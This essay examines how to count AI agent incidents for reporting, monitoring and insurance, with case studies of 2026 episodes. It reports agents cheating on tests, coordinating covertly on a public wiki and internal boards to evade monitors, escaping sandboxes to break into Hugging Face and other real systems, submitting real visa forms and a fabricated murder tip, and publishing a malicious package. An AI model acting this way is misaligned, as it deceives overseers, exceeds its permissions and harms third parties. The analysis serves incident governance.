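# What counts as one incident when an AI agent misbehaves

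## What an incident is and why its boundaries matter

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which the use of an AI system leads to harm. Regulators collect reports of incidents, developers watch for them in their logs, and insurers and courts decide who pays for them. They all need to know where one incident ends and the next begins. This is obvious when a driverless car hits a cyclist. But when a program makes the same small mistake in thousands of places at once, or does its damage so slowly that no one can name the day it began, the facts alone aren't enough to decide whether there was one incident or many thousands.

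According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the field has yet to settle when a single incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, and how to count the harm from one model when it falls on many people or comes from many separate installations. They point out that the definition of an incident determines what companies must do and what they are liable for. Yet definitions differ between databases, and none of the AI laws they examined defines "incident" on its own.

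The question is hardest to answer for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions such as running code, using websites or sending messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent incident as any event involving an agent's use that directly or indirectly causes harm, for example when a hidden instruction in an email tricks an agent into leaking private data. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop, and many runs of the same model can happen at once. A deployment is one organisation's installation of an AI system for its own use. Thousands of deployments can use the same model, and a fault in that model is present in all of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for the general-purpose models that businesses build on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo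 and colleagues, 2026).

### Harm with no clear edges

Gradual harm builds up over time, with no single moment at which it happens. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a hard case for the editors of the public AI Incident Database. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the natural start would be when the faulty component entered the process, but nobody knows exactly when that was. The end is also unclear, since many children went into foster care and the families had severe money troubles. It is also not obvious whether to record one incident or one for each family.

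Distributed harm falls on many victims, places or copies of a system, and it is often small in each. In the first half of 2026 researchers tried out a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention, running ten cases through them. One was a flood of sexualised images of real people, made without their consent by users of the Grok chatbot at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, judged that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point scale of severity and the whole flood 4 or 5. (Their own scale did not quite bear this out. On its written descriptions no single category of harm got past 3, because distress and loss of dignity have no good place on it.)

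Harm can be both gradual and spread across many people. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues call a situation like this a standing condition. It has no onset or point of resolution and contains no identifiable single incident.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are worth recording because people can learn from them, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes, but any method that counts incidents by counting injuries leaves them out.

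### One faulty update, six ways to count it

An invented case helps distinguish the possibilities. A provider supplies a billing agent to three firms. One faulty update makes the agent overcharge 4,000 customers of each firm twice over 60 days, by €40 each time. That comes to 12,000 customers, 24,000 wrong charges and €960,000 in overcharges.

The smallest unit that could count as an incident is a single act, which gives 24,000 incidents. Every charge leaves a line in a log, so a computer can count them. But someone still has to decide what counts as one act. To make one charge, the agent looks up an account, calculates the amount and sends an invoice, and the log may well have a line for each step.

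The number of runs depends on how engineers happened to set up the agent's work. The same faulty invoices count as 24,000 runs if the agent treats each invoice as a separate task, but only six if it bills a firm's whole customer list once a month. The customers lost the same money either way, so the number of runs is a poor measure of harm, though individual runs are useful to an engineer who wants to replay what went wrong.

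Counting each victim as one incident gives 12,000 incidents. A customer would recognise this count, and anyone paying compensation needs it. But if a checking program had stopped every wrong invoice before it went out, the count would be zero, even though the fault would still have existed. The count also misses some harm that, as Paeth and colleagues note, shows up only in the aggregate and may be impossible to observe in any one person.

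Counting by deployment gives three incidents. One reason to count this way is that each firm had its own customers, its own accounts department and its own chance to notice the overcharging. The drawback is that a firm with 4,000 overcharged customers counts the same as a firm with four.

One can also count by time, treating the 60 days as a single episode or each monthly billing round as its own. This requires accurate dates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, dates the start of an incident in which harm built up to the first harmful interaction or output with a known date. The release of a system does not normally count as the start, and neither does a flaw that nobody exploited. By that rule, the billing episode began with the first wrong charge, even if the faulty update had been on the firms' computers for a week.

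The last option is to count by root cause, the underlying fault that several failures share. Here the root cause is the update, so the count is one. Ezell and colleagues reason that incidents result from a chain of causes, and that a fault in how developers trained or built a system can cause whole classes of incidents. Their example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought that several changes might have together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. So a root cause may take a long time to find and may turn out to be several causes. It is also unclear how far back to trace the causes. If the provider's careless testing lets through a second bad update a year later, treating each update as a root cause gives two incidents, while treating the careless testing as the root cause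 gives one.

### What reporting, monitoring and liability need

A duty to report needs a defined unit to determine when a threshold is met and the reporting deadline starts. If each charge counts as a separate incident, no €40 error will look serious to a regulator, and the provider will report nothing; without a threshold, the regulator will get 24,000 reports of the same fault. Gomez and colleagues found that current rules tend towards underreporting because they assess incidents one by one and miss cumulative harm. They conclude that agreeing on the unit of analysis has to come before writing the triggers. This seems right, because a threshold of so many victims or euros is meaningless until someone has said what those victims or euros must have in common.

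It can also be difficult to say when an incident starts and ends. The European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a detection date, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them. The end date could be the day the provider withdrew the update, the day the last customer lost money or the day the last refund arrived, and these could be months apart.

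Monitoring is meant instead to show whether things are getting better or worse, which a raw count cannot do. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that the number of recorded incidents can rise because each use has become more dangerous, because people use the system more, or because the press has started paying attention. Driverless cars are an exception because California collects both collision reports and miles driven, so an analyst can calculate incidents per mile. For other systems, the unit needs a matching measure of use. The 24,000 wrong charges mean little without the total number of invoices the agent sent, as do three faulty deployments without the total number of deployments. The unit must also not depend on how much publicity an incident receives. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, 75 driverless-car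 incidents had produced 565 media reports.

Different sources also count different units. Monitoring programs record acts and runs, while complaints come from victims. Both are necessary. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose relying less on incidents and instead tracking the rate of harm, with an alarm when it departs from its usual level, much as banks do with fraud losses. No one would then have to decide where an incident begins and ends, but developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, and reliable baselines will take years of data held mostly by private companies.

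Assigning liability requires a unit that ties a loss to someone who must pay for it. For a customer who wants €80 back, the right unit is plainly the victim. An insurer, however, has to count how many times the terms of its policy apply.

### How the count changes what an insurer pays

A liability policy pays when the policyholder owes money to others. Many such policies apply their terms to each occurrence, the insurance term for whatever the policy treats as a single incident. The deductible is the part of the loss from each occurrence that the policyholder must cover before the insurer pays anything. The limit is the most the insurer pays for one occurrence. It applies no matter how many people are injured or make claims, according to *per occurrence limit*, a glossary entry from the insurance publisher IRMI. Policies usually also cap the total for the year, which is left aside here.

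Suppose the provider owes the full €960,000, and its policy has a deductible of €100,000 per occurrence and a limit of €500,000 above that. If the update is one occurrence, the provider bears the first €100,000 and the insurer pays €500,000 of the remaining €860,000. If each deployment is an occurrence, there are three losses of €320,000. The insurer pays €220,000 on each, which is under the limit, for a total of €660,000. If each customer is an occurrence, every loss is €80, which is below the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing. The table adds the other units, assuming the agent billed each firm's customers in one run a month.

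| One occurrence is | Occurrences | Loss in each | Insurer pays | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the update | 1 | €960,000 | €500,000 | €460,000 |
| a monthly billing round | 2 | €480,000 | €760,000 | €200,000 |
| a deployment | 3 | €320,000 | €660,000 | €300,000 |
| a run | 6 | €160,000 | €360,000 | €600,000 |
| a customer | 12,000 | €80 | €0 | €960,000 |
| a charge | 24,000 | €40 | €0 | €960,000 |

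As the number of occurrences increases, the payment rises and then falls, because each further occurrence gives the provider another limit to draw on but also another deductible to pay. For a total loss L in n equal occurrences, with deductible D and limit M, the insurer pays the smaller of nM and L − nD, or nothing if L − nD is below zero. With these figures, the payment is highest at two occurrences and falls to zero at ten. So neither side always benefits from a higher count or a lower one. The provider would argue for three occurrences rather than one, but for one rather than 12,000, and the insurer would argue the opposite each time.

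In *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered when an insurer could treat many claims as one. The case concerned 214 investors in holiday resorts in Turkey and Morocco, who accused a firm of solicitors and its successor of releasing their money without adequate security. Their claims came to over £10 million, and the insurance paid at most £3 million per claim. The policy let the insurer combine claims that arose from similar acts in "a series of related matters or transactions". The insurer said that there was one claim. The investors' side said that every investor had a separate claim, or at least that the two resorts were separate. Lord Toulson said that such clauses can help the insurer, by capping the sum insured, or the policyholder, by capping the deductibles, so courts should favour neither a broad nor a narrow reading. On the facts, the court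 combined the investors' claims within each resort but kept the two resorts separate. The two groups of claims bore "a striking similarity, but that is not enough". On that reasoning, 24,000 wrong charges would not count as one claim merely because they were alike, since the transactions themselves would also have to be connected.

Insurers also worry that if the three firms and thousands of others each carry their own insurance, one bad update can cause a loss under every policy in the same week. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, has said that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent, but not one upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. An insurer that wants to know its exposure therefore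 has to track root causes, even where its contracts count incidents differently.

Courts have several competing tests for counting occurrences, some of which ask how close together the losses were in time and place. Trout and colleagues think such tests work poorly for digital harm. The billing agent's errors, for example, happened on three firms' computers over two months, and how far apart they were doesn't help us decide whether to count them as one occurrence. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider stating in the contract what connects losses, for instance by specifying whether losses from similar AI errors that trace back to one bad dataset count as a single loss. A clause that joined all losses from one software update would settle the billing case at €500,000, leaving the provider €160,000 worse off than a clause that counted deployments.

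## OpenAI's agents in 2026: a German wiki and the Hugging Face break-in

Real cases are less clear-cut than the invented one, in which the billing agent had one fault, a known start date and a full list of customers. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing did two things the company had not intended. Some used an old German-language wiki as a message board, where they swapped answers to their tasks. Others broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Investigators have since published a good deal about both episodes, but the published totals and dates vary, and it is still unclear whether the two count as one incident.

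### Counting the wiki edits

DseWiki is a wiki for software developers, about 25 years old and largely dormant by 2026. Anyone can edit it. Its name and language are German, but it is in Graz, Austria, not in Germany as most reports said (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*). Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, made the episode public on September 4, 2026.

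*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, by the programmer Willison (2026), takes the main dates from their report. Agents made test edits on May 11 and began posting lists of links to DseWiki on May 24. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on June 2. Editing surged on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and stopped on June 22. A last burst followed on July 1 and 2, on a different topic. Judging by the messages, the agents' tasks had a time limit, and they left each other answers to finish in time.

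Both the start and end dates are debatable. The technology site tbreak describes the activity of May 11 as attempts on a group of German-language wikis, and dates the first successful edit to May 24. The later date fits better with the rule in *Whose Risks Count?* that an incident starts with the first harmful output. More than a week passed without activity between June 22 and the burst in July, and the topic had also changed, so the burst could count as a second incident or as the end of the first.

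The researchers' published dataset holds 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages, under 3,103 agent names. Other reports give larger figures, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* helps explain why. Reuters gave only a minimum, more than 15,000 edits. The researchers estimated roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits to DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Some accounts, including Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), attributed the 18,000 figure to DseWiki alone. Cornelißen's lower figure of 13,400 probably covers only the DseWiki part of the dataset. Moltchat Agent Commons' *Explore like your agent did*, an online archive of the data, puts that part at 92% of the edits, or about 13,500.

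That leaves about 3,500 DseWiki edits that are among the 17,000 but apparently not in the dataset. They may be edits to pages that moderators later deleted, which a server log can still list but a count of surviving text would miss. The gap may also arise because "suspected" agent edits are a wider class than edits that certainly came from agents. Totals for the same few weeks therefore differ by a third, mostly for reasons other than arithmetic errors. A rule for incidents of more than 15,000 acts would cover DseWiki on some of these counts but not on others.

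The number of agents is even less certain. Ars Technica reports 3,700 self-chosen names, while the dataset has 3,103. The number of runs could be higher or lower than either figure, because one run could have used several names and several runs could have chosen the same one. The researchers were working from public pages and had no reliable way to match names to runs. OpenAI, which started the runs, is much better placed to do so.

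The moderators saw the problem as a steady flow of new pages. The dataset has about three edits for every page, so 13,000 edits in a week would mean an estimated 4,000 pages, or nearly 600 a day, for a volunteer who was deleting them in alphabetical order. By June 19 agents had noticed the deletions and were making backup copies. The copies make counting even harder, because a page and its backup carry the same message and deleting pages led agents to create more.

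No single edit did serious harm. Each put some text or links on a little-used site, and a moderator could remove it. Anyone who assessed the edits one at a time would have found nothing to report, which is the gap that Gomez and colleagues found in current rules. Together, the edits did harm the wiki. Volunteers spent part of June cleaning up, and for a time the agents had in effect taken over the site.

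Some of the messages contained tactics for cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). To the moderator, such a message is one more page of spam, but it is much more serious for OpenAI because thousands of other agents could read it and act on it. How much an edit matters therefore depends on how many agents are reading, and counting each edit as a separate incident leaves that out.

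### How far the wiki episode extends

According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, a retired software developer named Helmut Leitner provides the hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. That makes six victims if we count websites, but perhaps only one if we count the people who have to deal with the problem.

Within hours of the first report, volunteers were finding traces of agents elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Five days later, the list of sites had grown by at least twelve. Nolan (2026) describes several in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher received close to 30 edits between May and July. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents traded more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer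 statistics. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. Byrd told Nolan that the new finds suggested agents were active both before and after the period in the original report. Von Arx's group soon had 23 further sites on its list, and she told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Thirty edits to a chemistry wiki would hardly deserve their own record. Grouping them with DseWiki makes them a detail of one large incident, while separating them leaves twenty-odd incidents, most of them tiny. Under the UK Supreme Court's reasoning in the *AIG* case, similarity alone would not be enough to group them. The text-sharing sites have a stronger link, since researchers traced the messages there to the same group of agents, which was again pooling answers to test tasks. The link is weaker for the Vanderbilt traffic, where the agents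 were mainly loading a page repeatedly.

In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, added that it had found unapproved edits to its wikis by agents it believes OpenAI ran (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). Almost all the edits were tests, and none were on pages that general readers see. The foundation also found failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, which are near misses. One of its services had partly gone down in May, and it thinks a flood of requests from the agents may have contributed. The outage is perhaps the most tangible harm that anyone has connected with this activity. It is also the hardest to attribute to the agents, because no single request brings a service down and the foundation does not claim that their requests were enough to do it.

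All of this became public late, and through outsiders. Von Arx and her colleagues began looking for stray agents on the internet only after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, nobody noticed the takeover until late August, though the moderator had seen the pages in June, perhaps without knowing what was making them. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI reached the wiki on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI officials learned of the episode weeks before it became public.

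That gives at least four possible dates of detection. The moderator found the spam on June 2, an OpenAI employee may have recognised it on June 21, company officials knew by some point in the summer, and the researchers worked out what it was in late August. A reporting deadline that runs from detection needs one of these dates and cannot work with all four. (OpenAI did file a report on the wiki with the European Commission, which would not say when it arrived.)

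### Hundreds of agents and one break-in

The Hugging Face episode grew out of a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running on its models in July. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across one another's traces, and started leaving messages in an internal OpenAI tool, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about how the test was scored.

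OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack.

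These counts are better than any for the wiki, because the investigators had a transcript of each run. They still had to decide what to count. The raw copy of the message board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these began with the letters that agents used to mark a message, but most were fragments, since each file that an agent posted was split across hundreds or thousands of entries. Reassembled, they came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, with enough left over to bring the total above 70,000. The other 18.8 million entries did not look like communication, but judging by a sample, more than nine in ten of them had to do with cheating on hacking tasks. The total is therefore about 70,000 if the investigators count acts of communication, but in the millions if they count every trace of cheating.

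The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were a small minority of all runs. But among agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. The two proportions suggest quite different things about how readily an agent joins in. An agent could also be on the board without taking part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that read the board and declined to help, and mentions a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

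Counting by run also works badly here because the agents divided the work. One found a way to read data from a Hugging Face server, another got commands to run there, and others acted as coordinators and assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones only because they worked as a group. The seven hundred runs produced one intrusion over a few days, in which agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. On the wiki, by contrast, each edit was complete in itself, so one could count the edits separately, though the count would be useless.

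Counting by victim gives three incidents. On their way to Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. They also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. Each of the three organisations had its own losses and its own view of when the incident began and ended.

### What the choice of dates leaves out

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators agreed to examine, June 26 to July 13. Fortune (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13, because nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read were from July 7 or later, after OpenAI had restarted its tests. OpenAI's own timeline is much longer than either period.

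| Dates | Length | What they take in |
|---|---|---|
| July 7 to 13 | 7 days | The restarted tests, the rebuilt message board and the attack on Hugging Face |
| June 26 to July 13 | 18 days | Also the agents' first administrator access to an internal OpenAI tool, and an outage they caused there on July 4 |
| May 12 to July 19 | 69 days | Also the first message board, which appeared during training, and the later compromise of an OpenAI research cluster |

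The company said it started the period on June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the internal tool that day, and ended it on July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Each reason is sensible, but the first is about OpenAI's systems and the second is about Hugging Face's. If the company had used its own systems for both dates, the period would have run until July 19, when agents gained administrator access to the research cluster and OpenAI began to stop the tests. If it had used Hugging Face's systems for both, the period would have started around July 9 or 10, when agents first looked for a way in.

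Important events happened before the week of July 7. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. Counting only the week of July 7 makes the episode a test that went badly wrong over a few days. Adding May and June shows that the company had warnings for about six weeks and then restarted the tests, which matters far more to anyone deciding whether OpenAI was at fault.

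The investigation was also limited by subject. The investigators were not to consider whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other targets, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled the matter. These limits would have excluded the wiki whatever the dates. Its last edits, on July 1 and 2, fall within the agreed period, and its busiest week ended only four days before it began.

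Critics thought the terms were too narrow. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, and Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". But Wijk and colleagues could not have covered ten weeks in the same depth. They spent six days on the premises, the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data when they asked.

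OpenAI disclosed the earlier and later events in its own report, published the same day, but nobody independent checked that part. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI's choice of what to count as the incident therefore also determined which events outsiders verified and which the public has to accept on the company's word.

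OpenAI had already had trouble with this kind of boundary in July. After an outage on July 4, it opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials, and rebuilt the tool, which unintentionally erased the agents' message board. It then resumed the tests. The people running the response did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents talking to each other, though another team had seen signs of it in May. They treated the outage and the security flaw as a self-contained incident, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner. Treating each outage separately is reasonable for an engineer restoring a service, but it can hide a pattern from someone watching for dangerous behaviour.

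### One incident, two or more

On September 5, 2026, the day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI explained why it had handled the two episodes differently. The Hugging Face break-in had compromised the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it with a conventional security response and disclosed its role. It had regarded the wiki as misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, and as similar to cases it had already described. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and written about it in research publications. But it conceded that misalignment had begun to have new kinds of real-world impact and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it, and it promised its own framework.

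This distinction is a sensible guide to who has to act quickly, since Hugging Face had to shut out an intruder and revoke credentials, while DseWiki needed only a clean-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real. But the distinction sorts the episodes by their consequences, which tells us little about whether they had the same cause. OpenAI's own analysis names misalignment as a main reason for the break-in. The company found four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency of agents to adopt each other's goals. The first and third are also central to the wiki episode, so the break-in looks like the same kind of event, misalignment that happened to end in a security breach.

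There is more evidence for a shared cause. The two episodes began a day apart, with the first test edits on May 11 and the first note in OpenAI's internal tool on May 12. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in. It believes the habit came from training agents to work together. Typically, an agent would leave a note in an outside system to aid its own memory, and other agents would find it and realise they could use the system to collaborate. This description fits DseWiki quite well. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising various kinds of message boards since at least May.

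The events of July 8 support the same conclusion. OpenAI had wiped the old board on July 6, so the new agents could not simply have continued using it. Yet they set up a new board on July 8, and about five hours later an agent that did not know about it started a second, which became the main one. If agents keep arriving at the same idea independently, the most likely explanation is something in how OpenAI trained them or set up their tasks. This is a problem for any test that requires an unbroken chain of events, because the behaviour came back even though the wipe had broken the chain.

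The argument for counting two incidents is that their circumstances differed. The researchers who found the wiki activity think a separate group of agents was responsible, because those agents had permission to use the web, while the ones that attacked Hugging Face did not and had to break out first. The tasks also differed. The wiki agents seem to have been looking up public statistics under time pressure. The Hugging Face agents had plenty of time and were attempting hacking problems, many of which they could not solve. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly.

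One can also ask whether a single repair would have prevented both episodes. Better isolation of the hacking tests might have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have protected DseWiki, which agents could reach with permission. Removing the impossible tasks would not have helped DseWiki either. Training agents not to communicate without authorisation might have prevented both episodes, and so might monitoring that covered every test. The answer therefore depends on which repair one considers, just as the number of root causes in the billing case depended on how far back one traced them.

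The case for a single root cause depends largely on which model edited the wiki, and at what stage of its development. Willison raises the possibility that the agents were still in training and that later runs learned through training where to find the wiki, though he says he would want OpenAI to confirm it. If the same training run produced the agents in both episodes, the case would be strong. If the models only had similar training, it would be weaker, and it would be harder to decide which other incidents share the cause. Wijk and colleagues mention that incidents involving other companies' agents have also included improvised message boards. A cause broad enough to cover those would combine unrelated events at several companies into one incident, which wouldn't help anyone who has to file a report or pay a claim.

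Public records already reflect the disagreement. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists the thousands of wiki edits as one incident, dated May 24. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists the wiki edits twice, in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026). A third OECD entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers the wiki and Hugging Face together. The text of these entries is AI-generated, and the first two misdate the events to 2024 and 2023, so the separate entries probably result more from software grouping news stories than from anyone's considered view. Still, a researcher who took the monitor's entries at face value would count three incidents, while the database lists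 one for the wiki.

On the evidence so far, it seems best to count the wiki case and the break-in as two incidents that probably share part of their cause. They had different victims, and OpenAI could have prevented either one without preventing the other. The break-in itself seems best counted as one incident, even though the compromise of OpenAI's research cluster came mostly after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The tests that started on July 7 were still running on July 19, so splitting the break-in by victim would separate things that agents in the same batch of tests did in the same fortnight.

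Hugging Face can work out its losses without knowing about DseWiki, but the wiki mattered to OpenAI's safety staff. If the researchers are right that someone at the company saw it on June 21, OpenAI restarted the hacking tests more than two weeks after it had evidence that agents were secretly pooling their work. That evidence would have been useful only to someone who saw the wiki and the internal message board as the same problem.

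## How AI developers count their own incidents

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in one incident, although several of its models took part and entered more than one organisation's systems. No rule required this, and other developers counted differently in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used two methods within a month, counting its most serious cases roughly by attack and its milder ones by kind of behaviour.

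### Twenty visa applications and a murder tip

The milder cases appeared on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic named none of the organisations involved and gave less detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

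Some of the detail came from the government instead. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a State Department official said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that during automated testing, Claude made up an eyewitness account of an unsolved murder and submitted it through the Philadelphia police website. The White House responded by demanding that AI companies disclose such incidents immediately.

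Counting by form gives 20 incidents, or 21 with the murder tip. An official who wants to remove the false applications needs this number because each application is a separate entry in the department's system.

The number of runs is not public. There were presumably at least two, since a run is unlikely to have lasted from May to August, and there could have been as many as 20. If the 19 forms in August all came from one run, that would suggest the agent kept retrying after something went wrong. It would be more worrying if each form came from a different run, because copies of the model would have made the same bad decision independently.

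Counting by month gives two incidents. The rise from one form to 19 could mean that Claude's behavior got much worse, or Anthropic may have run more tests in August. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many runs in each month gave Claude an opportunity to submit the form.

Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that practice environments had failed to load. The agents then seem to have turned to the real site. That could be one cause for all 20 forms, or two if the environments broke for different reasons in May and August. This is only part of the explanation, because a broken practice site does no harm unless the agent goes on to fill in a real form. Engineers can repair the practice site, but another will break sooner or later, so they also have to correct the agent's behaviour.

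Anthropic's categories describe the behaviour. The visa forms and the murder tip both seem to belong under sensitive forms, so all 21 submissions would be one item in a list of four. This grouping is useful for training Claude not to submit such forms, but a detective might see little in common between an incomplete visa application that nobody processed and an invented witness to a murder.

### Four break-ins and seven runs

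Anthropic had used a different unit for its cybersecurity cases. They arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve hidden data. On July 30 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The incidents spanned six runs, according to TechSpot.

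In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, and they contained a fourth case, from January. By September 9, Anthropic was reporting four incidents made up of seven runs. Three were single runs. The other consisted of four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise and attacked the same real company, whose name was similar to the fictional target's.

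The four runs apparently count as one incident because they had the same target. They didn't work together as the Hugging Face agents had, and Anthropic found no attempt at coordination in any of its cases. Counting by target works poorly for the incident that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 put three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the main site where programmers get ready-made Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic counts this as one incident too, although counting by affected system would give at least 15.

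All four could also be counted as a single incident. The same outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises, and each time a misconfiguration left Claude connected to the internet although its instructions said it was not. Anthropic believes that none of the break-ins would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. It also identified two recurring faults in the models, which tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the first fault in the models' training and did not find one.

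The total also depends on where Anthropic drew the line for severity. After finding the fourth case, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Four is therefore a count of cases above a severity threshold, and a poor measure of how often Claude did something it shouldn't have. Claude had sent all 20 visa applications by September 9. According to the White House task force that Anthropic briefed, the company discovered the misuse of government systems only in late September, and it ranks the October cases as significantly less severe than the break-ins.

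### OpenAI's framework and the case for counting mechanisms

On September 16 OpenAI published the reporting framework it had promised after the wiki episode. The framework gives priority to new mechanisms (roughly, new ways for a model to go wrong) and to changes in known behaviours. It sets timelines of six and twelve business days. OpenAI's first six reports under the framework may not correspond to six events, because a report on a mechanism could be based on one run or on thousands.

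Counting incidents by mechanism helps engineers learn from them. Once engineers know that an agent may turn to a live website when its practice copy fails, they can look for the same weakness in their other tests, and so can engineers at other companies. They learn very little from the twentieth visa form that they didn't learn from the first. A list of mechanisms is also short enough to read, unlike a list of every wrong act.

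The drawback is that such a list doesn't show how often something happened or how many people it affected. Agents from OpenAI posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report. That might be one mechanism, but each user whose picture is online has a separate complaint, and the users may want to know whether it could happen again next week. (Even 53 is not a count of people, since one user may have uploaded several of the images.)

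OpenAI's second priority, changes in known behaviour, partly solves this, because a mechanism that suddenly becomes more common counts as a change. But harm can also grow without any change in behaviour, and then there may be nothing new to report. For example, if one run in 10,000 posts a private image, going from 100,000 runs a week to a million raises the number of images posted from ten a week to a hundred.

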